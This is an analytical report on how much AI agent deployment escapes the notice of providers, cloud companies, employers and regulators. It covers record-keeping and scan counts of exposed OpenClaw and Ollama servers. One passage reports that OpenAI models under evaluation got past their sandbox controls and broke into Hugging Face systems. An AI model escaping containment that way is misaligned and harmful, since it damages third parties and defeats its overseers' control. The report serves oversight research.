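# How much AI agent deployment is invisible to the institutions meant to govern it

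## Deciding what counts as an invisible agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model uses tools, such as a web browser or an email program, to pursue a goal over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can open a folder of invoices, write a short program to total them, run it, correct an error and email the result to an accountant while the user does something else. In *Governing AI Agents*, an article on how the law should treat such software, Kolt (2025) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. He also applies a concern from economics, that whoever delegates a task has less information about the work than the person or system carrying it out.

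Institutions that want to govern agents from outside usually have even less information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. An agent can be visible to one party and hidden from another. For example, an employer may know nothing about an agent even though a software company on another continent has a record of its every step. So before anyone can estimate what share of agent deployment is hidden, or judge which rules could work despite that, they need to specify whom it is hidden from and what the share is measured against.

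### The parts of an agent and who holds the records

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a definition for finding agents on office computers. It counts software as an agent if it connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to act with. This includes both commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms, has further requirements, including memory that persists between interactions, so it excludes a throwaway script that does one job and keeps nothing. The wider definition is better for estimating hidden deployment because it includes such scripts. Inventories miss them because they have no installer and no vendor with a customer list.

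Under either definition an agent has five parts, and their records are kept in different places. The model produces the text that directs the other parts. A model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs a model on its own servers and sells access, can log each call. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, the only log is whatever the person running it chooses to keep.

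The agent software around the model supplies tools, memory and standing instructions. The main example here is OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released under another name in November 2025. Li and colleagues describe OpenClaw as one long-running process with a gateway for incoming connections, a controller that passes messages to a model, an engine that executes commands, installable extensions called skills, and adapters for chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It stores its long-term memory and passwords as plain text on the user's own machine, so reading them requires access to that machine.

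An agent's tools connect to outside services, such as a mail service, a code repository or a shop, and each service can record the requests it receives. The machine may be a laptop, which only its owner can inspect, or a server, for which a cloud company has a contract and a bill. The last part is the account, the login or payment card that links the other parts to a person. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) divides agents in data centres in a similar way and adds that a single party rarely controls all the components.

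An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work. An agent is self-hosted when its software runs on a machine the deployer controls, whether or not the model runs there too.

### Who can see what in five deployments

When a vendor runs the agent, as with ChatGPT Work or Microsoft Copilot, files and prompts pass through the vendor's servers, according to TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent*. The vendor can see the goal, the steps and the account, but it doesn't have to keep a record of them. Chan and colleagues noted that by 2024 some providers were already offering business customers versions without logs.

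*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control, examines agents that a vendor builds into a commercial product. The client organisation receives a filtered report of its own activity, and only the vendor can compare patterns across clients. If an employee uses a private account, the employer does not get even that report. The agent is then unsanctioned, meaning that somebody uses it inside an organisation without the approval or knowledge of the people responsible for its systems.

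The records are split differently when OpenClaw runs on a work laptop with a paid key to a commercial model. (A key is a password used to charge usage to an account.) Suppose an employee messages OpenClaw to ask it to follow up on late invoices. OpenClaw sends the request, with its instructions and memory, to the model's provider. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to use one tool, in this case to search a folder. OpenClaw runs the search on the laptop with the employee's privileges and sends back the result. The model then returns another tool call, to send an email, and the loop continues until the job is done.

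The provider's servers generated every one of those tool calls. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it, assumes that a provider's log holds the input, output, time, session and account for each call. The provider has no record of anything that happened outside its servers, including whether the email went out, what else ran on the laptop, and what the agent software removed or rewrote before it sent the text.

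The employer may have none of this. According to Canale and Soulis, a company network carries only an encrypted connection, often through a delivery service that unrelated websites also use. The connection doesn't identify the program that opened it, and the check misses any laptop outside the office network. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, writes that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Lin was announcing a product meant to lift such bans, which is a reason for some caution about "most". A ban makes any remaining copies unsanctioned but doesn't show how many there are.

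OpenClaw can also use a local model through Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models on the user's machine. The agent is still self-hosted, with the same chat window and folder of memory files, but there is no longer a provider's record of its tool calls. Canale and Soulis point out that most agents let the user switch between routes to a model with a single environment variable, a line of configuration. Some routes lie between a provider's own service and a local model. An aggregator such as OpenRouter resells many companies' models through one interface, and a relay passes requests on from an arbitrary web address, so a provider's account record may identify only the middleman.

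In a third arrangement, the deployer rents a server, downloads an open-weight model and runs the model and agent software together, so no model provider is involved. The cloud company knows who pays, for which machine, and roughly how hard the machine works. It is much harder for the company to tell whether the load comes from agents, a customer-service chatbot or something else, and Chan and colleagues' proposal for oversight by cloud companies leaves open whether they can. Using an open-weight model does not by itself remove the provider, because platforms such as Groq and Together AI host these models and sell access to them, and they can see their customers as well as OpenAI can see its own.

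When an agent runs on a small open-weight model on a home computer, no cloud company is involved either. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends models for running agents on its home graphics cards, down to a version of Alibaba's Qwen for cards with 6 to 8 gigabytes of memory. OpenClaw's documentation warns that local models lack the safety filters of hosted ones. Bollinger and colleagues found that this setup has no billing relationship and no third party that could see the agent. Only the agent's web traffic reaches the outside world, and one engineer told them that it looks the same as traffic from a person using the same machine.

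The same engineer thought the reasoning of models on hardware under $5,000 was "extremely limited". Bollinger and colleagues interviewed only four experts on this subject, who mostly expected that agents would usually run as local software with a model in the cloud. If they are right, the agents that are hardest to detect, which run their models locally, are also the weaker ones. These judgements date from the first half of 2026, and small models change quickly.

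AI developers also run agents for their own purposes. The same company is then both model provider and employer, and sometimes owns the data centre too. Chan and colleagues count such internal use as deployment, and a July 2026 incident shows why it should be counted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models being tested for hacking ability got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main one involved was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

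Bailey (2026) recounts in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had detected and contained the attack without learning whose agent was responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in its evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations came together, because the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI.

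*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the EU's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and a proposed US federal act. It concludes that regulators know far less about internal deployment than about AI systems in general. The paper traces these gaps in information to product law, under which duties begin when a product reaches the market.

The table shows what each observer can see without searching a machine or obtaining a court order. The regulator's column is an inference. A regulator can ask for records only if some company has them and the regulator knows which company to ask.

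| Deployment | Model provider | Cloud company | Employer | Websites and services the agent uses | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent product that its vendor runs | Goal, tool calls, results, account | The vendor, as a customer | Vendor's reports for a work account; for a private one, at most traffic to the vendor | Requests to their own service | Nothing directly; can ask the vendor |
| OpenClaw on a laptop, commercial model, paid key | Every tool call, returned results, paying account; no view of the laptop | Nothing, unless it resells the model | At most an encrypted connection | Actions under the user's login | Nothing directly; can ask the provider |
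| Open-weight model on a rented server | No provider exists | Customer, payment, machine, load | Nothing, if the employee rents it privately | Actions, and the server's address | Nothing directly; can ask the cloud company |
| Small open-weight model on a home computer | No provider exists | Nothing | Nothing, unless the agent logs in to work systems | Actions that resemble the resident's own | Nothing, and no company to ask except the services |
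| Agents inside an AI developer | Whatever the developer logs | The developer, as a customer, or the same company | Same records as the provider | Actions, without the developer's name | What the developer reports or the law makes it disclose |

An estimate that a third of agents are invisible therefore means little unless it specifies to whom. Employers can't see vendor products used on private accounts, though these are fully visible to the vendors. The companies that sell models or computing power can, between them, see every kind of agent except those running on home computers. The services that receive agents' requests have some record of every kind of agent in the table, but they may not be able to tell that an agent sent a request, let alone whose agent it was.

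### The unit of the count

The number of AI agents depends on what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability, asks whether seventeen running copies of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen. Its psychological test counts one agent for each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires. Courts may find this test useful, but it will be hard to apply in a survey because, as the paper concedes, outsiders have to infer such a bundle from behaviour.

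*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which models how populations of agents might grow, uses a rule that is easier to apply. It counts active AI systems rather than machines, processes or calls to a model. A controller and its subagents (agents it starts for parts of a task) count as one unit if they act as one system. This is the sensible default for counting agents that escape notice. It also excludes software that somebody installed, tried once and forgot.

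None of the five observers sees active systems directly. Providers see accounts and sessions, and cloud companies see machines. According to OpenClaw's FAQ, a single gateway can serve one person's WhatsApp or a whole team's workspace. Canale and Soulis read configuration files on laptops, which prove that somebody set up an agent but not that it still runs. Chan and colleagues add that no method exists for determining when an agent has created a subagent. Every published number of agents is therefore converted from a count of something else, and the conversion can introduce more error than the counting.

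The invisible share also depends on whether one counts agents, actions, computing use or harm. In an invented example, 60 of 100 agents use commercial models and make 200 tool calls a day each, while the other 40 run small models at home and make 20 each. That is 12,000 calls a day from the first group and 800 from the second, so the commercial providers miss 40% of the agents but only about 6% of the actions. If a call to a small model takes a tenth of the computing power, they miss less than 1% of the computing use. If one of the home agents runs a scam that causes half of the victims' total financial losses, they miss at least half of the harm. Coverage, the share that an observation method can detect, also depends on what is counted, so a method with 94% coverage of actions may have only 60% coverage of agents.

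Harm matters most to a regulator and is the hardest of the four to measure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 disclosed incidents and security tests, and in 380 of them the AI system itself took the action. Each campaign gets one record however many artifacts it leaves behind, so the registry's percentages are shares of records and don't measure how many people were harmed. The registry also omits undisclosed incidents, and a victim's report may be the only evidence outsiders ever get of an agent on a home computer.

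Which governance scheme looks adequate depends on the choice of unit. Under usage monitoring, model providers examine the calls on their own servers and warn, restrict or cut off accounts, so they would naturally count actions. Tracking computing power means following chips and large cloud rentals. The EU's AI Act already uses a computing power threshold, but it applies to training models (10^25 operations, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it), not to running agents. Registration would require deployers to enter their agents in an official list, so it depends on them coming forward. The Act also has a register for high-risk systems, such as those that decide on hiring or credit, but the duty to register falls mainly on the companies that supply the systems. Among deployers, only public authorities have to register.

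## Counting self-hosted agents by scanning the internet

Outsiders can find some self-hosted agents by scanning the internet, without asking anyone for records. OpenClaw has a control panel, a web page where its owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. If the owner puts that page on the open internet, it responds to anyone who tries the right address, including a program that tries every address. Security companies run such programs all the time because attackers do too. A copy of agent software that responds to requests from the open internet is called an exposed instance. Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances in 2026 range from 17,470 to 605,904. The companies that published them were mostly counting instances that attackers could target, and much of the difference comes from how they counted.

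### How a scan finds OpenClaw

IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try them all. The newer system, IPv6, has far too many. Each address has 65,535 ports, numbered channels that let one machine offer several services at once. OpenClaw listens on port 18789 unless its owner changes the setting. Trying every port at every IPv4 address would take about 280 trillion attempts, so a scanner has to either cover less or take longer.

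In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes two ways that Bitsight, the security-ratings company where he works, scanned for OpenClaw. Bitsight's general scanner tries hundreds of ports per machine and takes a long time to cover the whole internet. On 27 January 2026 it found about 350 OpenClaw instances, but Cruz warns that these were only the ones it happened to reach that day. Bitsight then built a probe for port 18789 alone. The probe covered the internet in a few hours, so Bitsight could run it daily, but it missed every instance on any other port.

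An open port doesn't show which program is using it, so the scanner requests the page and compares the reply with a fingerprint, a feature that all copies of a program share. In *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (3 February 2026), the security company Hunt.io tried several fingerprints. The simplest was the title of the control panel, which could be "Clawdbot Control", "Moltbot Control" or "OpenClaw Control" because the project changed its name in late January. (Hunt.io mistook the three names for competing versions of the program, but this doesn't affect the total.) A title search on all ports found the 17,470 instances that the company analysed.

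Hunt.io's other fingerprints were mostly hashes, short codes computed from a page's text or from the technical headers a server sends with it, so that identical content gives an identical code. Hunt.io ran these searches only on port 18789 and a second OpenClaw port, 18791. The header hashes matched 8,260 instances, almost the same as the 8,258 that the title search found on the default port. The text hashes matched about 6,800, perhaps because they miss any version whose text is not on the list. Changing the fingerprint therefore changed the count by less than a fifth, while changing the ports searched changed it by more than half.

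Only 47.3% of Hunt.io's 17,470 instances were on port 18789. Another 30.1% were on port 80 and 18.9% on port 443, the ports ordinary websites use. Cruz explains that OpenClaw ends up on these ports because its panel blocks remote visitors who connect without encryption. Some owners get around this with a reverse proxy, a second program on the same machine that passes internet requests to OpenClaw as if they were local. Others turn the check off with a single setting and stay on 18789.

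A cruder method reads only the banner, the text with which a service identifies itself. The security blog CyberDesserts (2026) warns in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* that counts from banner searches and full fingerprinting can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

The scan returns a list of addresses and ports, which may contain duplicates. A server that answers on port 18789 and also, through a proxy, on port 443 can appear twice. SecurityScorecard, another ratings company, counted 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Some of the extra instances are probably duplicates, but others may be real, because one server can run several copies. Counting only addresses creates a different error, because a rented server can get a new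 address when it restarts and look like a second agent.

Whoever runs the scan also has to decide whether an instance still exists. Cruz notes that people experimenting with OpenClaw constantly start and stop their copies, often on $5 servers, and a database can still list a server that no longer exists. Censys, a company that sells access to a searchable database of its own internet scans, records when each reply came in, so CyberDesserts could restrict its search to replies received since 30 March. Bitsight's figure of more than 30,000 includes every distinct instance found in 13 daily scans between 27 January and 8 February, even those that had gone by the end.

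Some replies come from decoys, which are imitation servers that security researchers set up to record who attacks them. Cruz quotes a team whose decoy on port 18789 drew its first probes within minutes. A scan can count a decoy as an agent if it has the right page title. Censys (2026) removed hosts from its count of industrial equipment because they were probably not real devices. Hunt.io, Bitsight and CyberDesserts describe no such step for OpenClaw, so decoys inflate their counts by an unknown amount.

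### Why the 2026 counts disagree

The first counts agree better than the headlines suggested. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 instances on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search covered the two older page titles but not "OpenClaw Control", which the project had just adopted. Hunt.io found the new title on 8.8% of panels three days later, so Censys probably missed less than a tenth of the total by omitting it. The search also combined records filed by machine address with records filed by web address, and one installation could appear in both. Hunt.io found fewer instances than Censys while the software was spreading, and neither write-up explains why. The companies run separate scanners, which may not reach the same machines.

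According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, SecurityScorecard first found 24,034 instances by searching for a page title, then reached 40,214 by searching for OpenClaw's favicon, the small icon a browser displays beside a page's title. Techzine presents the increase as growth during the investigation, but the search method also changed, so the two effects can't be separated. Only 23,505 of the 40,214 had an active control panel. Three companies looking for OpenClaw panels published counts of 17,470, 21,639 and 23,505 within about ten days of each other. These are the most trustworthy of the 2026 figures because the method behind each is at least partly public and the results are close. An independent researcher, Maor Dayan, found 42,665 exposed instances, but Conscia, an IT services company, cites this figure without explaining how the instances were counted.

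The growth in late January was real. Bitsight's daily probe used the same method on the same port throughout, and the number of instances it found rose by 177% between 27 and 28 January. Search interest in the program had peaked the day before.

The next increase in SecurityScorecard's count is much harder to believe. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 addresses on 9 February. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported that the company's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February, far above other counts reported the same day. Bitsight had needed 13 days to find 30,000 distinct instances on the default port, and differences in the ports scanned explain only a factor of about two.

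The 135,000 figure came from SecurityScorecard's live tracking. The company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard that updates every 15 minutes. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that the dashboard once showed 42,900 unique addresses, and cites a press report that the dashboard's count of instances later passed 220,000. If both numbers are right, the dashboard was counting several instances per address, keeping old sightings in the total, or both. Press accounts of the 135,000 figure don't give a counting rule that would show which.

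In March an unidentified operator launched an "exposure watchboard" that counts OpenClaw instances exposed online. *250,000 AI Agent Instances Exposed on the Internet* (ngloverr, 2026) reported that month's total as about 250,000, and *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) gives it as 250,586. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) quotes a later total of 605,904, including 345,097 in China and 151,562 in the United States. The watchboard describes its entries as active, but each has a field for activity status, which would be unnecessary if the list dropped every dead instance. It also masks the addresses, so outsiders cannot check for duplicates, and it advertises a commercial product for securing agents. Without a stated method, its figures have little value as evidence.

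The two counts that differ most both came from the search engine Censys. On 24 March Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a search during an interview with VentureBeat and got almost 500,000 instances, compared with 230,000 a week earlier. On 31 March CyberDesserts searched only four OpenClaw ports and got 63,070. If Hunt.io's port shares still held, that limit would account for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about four unexplained. Maor may have searched for any mention of OpenClaw instead of the control panel, or included old records, but VentureBeat didn't print his query.

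The same problem came up again in May. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), a report on four security flaws, gave two counts of exposed servers, about 65,000 from the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 from its competitor ZoomEye. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* presented these as a single range, "approximately 65,000 to 180,000". But the counts come from separate databases, and the true number could lie outside that range.

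In the most recent OpenClaw count, for July, Censys found more than 54,000 exposed control panels (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) ranks OpenClaw second among AI products in the same data, behind n8n, a tool for automating office workflows, which had 113,926 servers. In total, Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software.

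The July preview had put that total higher, at 294,000 addresses. The October 2025 figure also fell, from about 183,000 in the preview to 164,088 in the final report. Both dropped by roughly a tenth, which suggests that Censys changed its counting rule and applied it to the earlier data too. This is a guess, because the company announced the removal of false hosts only for industrial equipment. Unlike with OpenClaw, the apparent change of method barely affected the growth rate, because Censys recalculated both figures.

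| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it covers | Main reason it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Two older page titles, no port limit | Omits the newest title; possible duplicates |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | 17,470 | Three page titles, no port limit | Lower than Censys, unexplained |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Port 18789 only | Cumulative over 13 days |
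| 9 February | Techzine | 40,214 | Icon matches | 23,505 had active panels; several instances per address |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's live count | Unexplained |
| March | AI Insight Log | 250,586 | Watchboard | No method |
| 24 March | VentureBeat | Almost 500,000 | Censys search, query unpublished | Unexplained |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Censys search, replies since 30 March | Four OpenClaw ports only |
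| After March | fanweixiao | 605,904 | Watchboard | No method |
| 15 May | Cyera | About 65,000 and 180,000 | Shodan and ZoomEye | Two databases, queries unpublished |
| July | Sabin | Over 54,000 | Censys, control panels | Port coverage not stated |

Two companies could narrow the range by comparing address lists. Suppose one scanner finds 20,000 addresses, another finds 18,000, and 12,000 are on both lists. The second scanner found 60% of what the first did. If it also found 60% of all instances, the total is 18,000 divided by 0.6, or 30,000. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and recapturing fish. The method assumes the two lists are independent, but scanners that both favour port 18789 tend to miss the same instances, so the estimate would be too low. It would still give some indication of how many instances both had missed, which none of the totals in the table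 can do.

### The reported fall by half

CyberDesserts compared its count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000, treating the two methods as comparable, and reported that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks. It attributed the fall to updates, safer settings and public warnings. That would encourage a regulator, since it would mean that publicity alone had halved a risk.

The calculation depends on the ports. Of the 63,070 instances, 63,005 were on port 18789 and 65 on the other three ports in the search. The search left out ports 80 and 443, where Hunt.io had found almost half of all instances in February. Suppose the default port still held 47.3% of them on 31 March. The total on all ports would then have been

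63,005 ÷ 0.473 ≈ 133,200

which is 1% below 135,000. The reported fall may be an artefact of searching half the places.

This depends on three assumptions, the first being that port shares stayed the same for eight weeks. The result is sensitive to it:

| Share of instances on port 18789 | Estimated total, 31 March | Change from 135,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.7% | 135,000 | None |
| 47.3% (Hunt.io, February) | 133,200 | −1% |
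| 67% | 94,000 | −30% |
| 90% | 70,000 | −48% |
| 100% | 63,005 | −53% |

The 67% is the share of exposed n8n servers that Hinton reports opened n8n's own port directly, with no proxy in front. OpenClaw's share could have moved toward that figure as its users changed. Li and colleagues describe a wave of adoption in China in March, with traffic from Chinese addresses up 1,436% in a month. CyberDesserts found about half of the remaining instances at the cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. If new users there followed installation guides that kept the default port, the share using that port rose and part of the fall was real.

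The second assumption is that Censys and Hunt.io count the same things. Hunt.io's shares appear to be shares of address and port pairs, so a server open on both 18789 and 443 is counted twice. If every panel on port 80 or 443 were also open on 18789, dividing by 0.473 would add only duplicates. The 133,200 is better read as an estimate of address and port pairs, which would put the number of installations between 63,000 and 133,000.

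The third is that SecurityScorecard's 135,000 is a count of live endpoints on all ports. The evidence is weakest for this one. Penligent doesn't date the dashboard's figure of 42,900 unique addresses, but if it comes from about the same time as the 135,000, the number of unique addresses rose nearly 50% by the end of March, even though CyberDesserts limited the ports it counted.

Other evidence is inconclusive. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had 250,829 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub on 3 March and 335,000 by 24 March, so interest was still growing quickly. But owners may have been restricting access to their panels at the same time, which stars don't measure. Censys's July count of over 54,000 is a little below the port-limited figure for March. If it covers all ports, exposure did fall substantially, but perhaps after March.

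Discussing a decline in exposed industrial devices in an April webcast, Censys researcher Emily Austin said it was hard to make causal statements because a scan records only whether a system is online. Likewise, a scan can't distinguish a user who deleted OpenClaw from one who moved it behind a private connection. But Austin also said that Censys can look back at earlier records. Repeating the March search without the port limit, on both March and mid-February data, would show whether the fall happened. Until someone does that, there is no good evidence for or against the 53% fall.

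### From exposed instances to installed agents

None of these counts include agents with the safest settings. According to Cruz, OpenClaw asks during setup where to accept connections. "Loopback" restricts it to the machine itself, "LAN" opens it on every network connection the machine has, and "Tailscale" admits only devices on the owner's private network. Censys describes two more ways to reach an agent remotely without opening its port: an SSH tunnel, which is an encrypted remote login, and a Cloudflare Tunnel, which routes visitors through the network company Cloudflare and hides the server's address. Censys knew of no public figure for how many people use the Cloudflare method.

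Sources disagree about OpenClaw's default setting. Censys writes that it listens only locally. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard says it listens on all connections, and SiliconANGLE and Constantinescu repeat this. Cruz's account of a setup menu suggests that the default may vary with the version or the way people install it. The default affects any estimate of hidden agents. If it is open, scans may count a large share of the copies on rented servers, but if it is closed, they count only copies whose owners changed it.

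On a home computer the default matters less, because a home router normally blocks connections that start outside. Hunt.io's data fit this. The company looked up the networks behind 2,500 of the addresses it had found and placed 98.6% at cloud and hosting companies, 20 addresses on internet providers' networks and 16 on business lines. Yet many owners run OpenClaw on an old laptop or a small desktop computer, and Cruz mentions people buying Mac Minis for the purpose. In practice, internet scans survey rented servers and provide almost no information about agents on personal machines.

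Scans are also limited in what they reveal about companies, because a server that an employee rents for work appears under the cloud company's name. Constantinescu repeats reports that many exposed instances came from corporate address ranges. Hunt.io's 16 business lines give that little support, but they would not include such rented servers. For the same reason, Cruz found most instances in the technology sector, with some in healthcare, finance and government. An employer scanning its own addresses will also miss a server that an employee rented privately.

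Estimating what share of all agents the exposed instances represent requires an independent count of the total, and the available figures are poor substitutes. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 GitHub stars by late April, but many people star software they never install, and others install it without starring it. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, announced two million visitors in one week, though a visit shows only interest. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 32,000 registered agents within days of opening in January, but one owner can register many agents, and most agents have no reason to join.

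*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, gives the only direct figure for OpenClaw use, "hundreds of thousands of active deployments" within weeks of its mass adoption. The survey doesn't explain how it got this figure. It also dates the mass adoption to late 2025, when OpenClaw was still little known according to Li and colleagues. Even in late January, Censys found only about 1,000 exposed instances.

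The exposed fraction of OpenClaw installations can't be estimated from public figures. The survey's "hundreds of thousands" of installations could mean anything from 200,000 to 900,000, and counts of exposed instances in early February ran from 17,470 to 40,214. Together these give an exposed fraction between 2% (the lowest count over the highest total) and 20% (the highest count over the lowest total). Even this tenfold range assumes that the survey's figure describes February and has some basis, and neither is known.

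Other statistics would help only in part. Downloads of OpenClaw's software package include updates and automatic reinstallations, so they could exceed the number of users many times over. Rankings of token use on model routers such as OpenRouter measure how much text models process for each application, but they leave out anyone who pays a model provider directly or runs a local model, and a few heavy users can account for much of the total. A better approach would be to ask a random sample of OpenClaw users which connection setting they chose. That would measure the exposed fraction directly, and dividing the count from a careful scan by that fraction would give the total number of agents.

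An exposed instance may also be an agent nobody uses. Maor told VentureBeat that organisations try out AI tools, lose interest and leave the agents running with their passwords intact. He calls these ghost agents. A scan counts an abandoned agent the same as one that handles a company's email all day. Most of the panels Censys found required an access token before showing anything, so Censys couldn't tell which were in use. One gateway can also serve a whole team, so a single entry may represent several users.

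Scanning also finds only software that accepts connections from the internet. OpenClaw is easy to count because its web page has a distinctive title. A script that checks a mailbox and calls a model opens no port, so the number of such agents could double without changing any scan's results. Scanning does work for other programs with web panels. In November 2026, Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for 15 programs that AI agents use to search for and break into vulnerable systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*, reports that the scans found about 4,200 exposed instances worldwide. Repeating a fixed method every day, as Bitsight did with OpenClaw for 13 days, makes it possible to see a trend.

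Unless decoys and duplicates make up most of the July figure, at least tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations were running on public servers that month. The scans give no upper limit on the total, because they can't detect copies that listen only locally.

Scans are more useful for finding someone to contact than for counting agents. DigitalOcean (35.2%), Alibaba (26.4%) and Tencent (12.3%) hosted almost three quarters of the addresses in Hunt.io's sample. Each company could match an address to a paying customer and send a warning, as Hunt.io suggested. Exposed instances are therefore among the least hidden self-hosted agents, so they are not a representative sample of the rest.

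## Estimating how many agents run on local open-weight models

An exposed OpenClaw panel is evidence of an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses a provider's model or a local one, which leaves no record with a provider. Researchers have tried to measure how common local models are by scanning for the programs that run them, mainly Ollama. Their counts of exposed Ollama servers range from 10,600 to 175,108, but none is a count of agents.

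### Running a model without a provider

To use Ollama, a person installs it and types a command with a model's name. Ollama downloads the model's parameters, and the model then runs entirely on the person's own computer. Any program on that computer can send text to Ollama through port 11434 and get the model's answer back. According to Ollama's documentation, this requires no login or key. Users need an account only to publish models, download private ones or use models that run on Ollama's own servers.

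Agent software can connect to Ollama almost as easily as to a provider, because Ollama imitates OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces. The command "ollama launch claude" starts Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with a downloaded model in place of Anthropic's. The agent still edits files and runs commands, but its tool calls pass between two programs on one machine. Whoever hosts the model file may have a record of the download, but that record looks the same whether the person wants an agent or a chatbot.

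Ollama users don't always run models locally. If a user signs in and picks a model whose name ends in "cloud", Ollama sends the request to its own servers and acts as a provider like any other. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama servers for 84 days in the summer of 2026. About 17% of the prompts that strangers sent to the decoys were for cloud models, presumably because the senders hoped to use the owner's account.

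### Counts of exposed Ollama servers

Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) notes that the program has no authentication and that its maintainers don't plan to add any. Anyone can therefore query an exposed server, and a scanner can retrieve a list of the models it holds.

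The largest study is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) with Censys. Over 293 days, its scans recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 hosts (machines at a single internet address) in 130 countries. The 36% of hosts that appeared exactly once accounted for less than 1% of sightings. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for about 76% of sightings.

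The headline figure is a running total, so it is much higher than the number of servers online at any moment. Each core host had about 240 sightings on average, which suggests that the scans recorded a reachable host roughly once a day. In that case an average day had

7,230,000 ÷ 293 ≈ 24,700

reachable hosts, a seventh of the headline figure. Machines that changed address may also inflate the headline figure, as they can in counts of OpenClaw.

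A single-day count supports the lower number. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in September 2025. More than half were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of the hosts there ran at least 49 services, whereas no host at the German company Hetzner ran more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were decoys, which often imitate dozens of services at once. Excluding every host with more than 45 services left about 10,600.

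SentinelLABS does not describe such a filter. Decoys stay online for months, so any left in its data would be concentrated in the persistent core, which otherwise seems the most reliable part of the study.

SentinelLABS also classified the hosts by network type. One method put 56% on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet providers. A coarser method put 32% on telecom and residential networks and another 32% on the largest cloud platforms. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of hosts had no network type assigned. Both telecom shares are much higher than for OpenClaw, where Hunt.io placed 98.6% of its sample at cloud and hosting companies. Scans for Ollama evidently reach some home machines. SentinelLABS found that these held more models on average than other hosts but were less likely to be running one when scanned.

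An earlier search covered more software and found a higher total. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese scanning database FOFA for 15 programs that people use with language models. By 20 April 2025, it had found 320,102 public services, 155,423 of them Ollama. The total includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 4,526 FastAPI pages, although Jupyter and FastAPI are programming tools with many uses unrelated to language models. It also includes 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat page that people often install alongside Ollama, so one installation can appear twice. The six programs whose main job is to run or serve models account for 168,710 services, 92% of them Ollama.

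Even the Ollama figure is probably much too high as a count of machines. Only about 32,000 services in the data used Ollama's default port, so some 123,000 of the Ollama entries answered on other ports. Censys, which scans every port, found most Ollama hosts on the default one. A likely explanation is that FOFA listed some machines many times because they answered on many ports, as decoys do. Hou and colleagues checked samples by hand and found 2.8% false positives, but this tested whether a reply matched the program, and a good decoy's reply does match.

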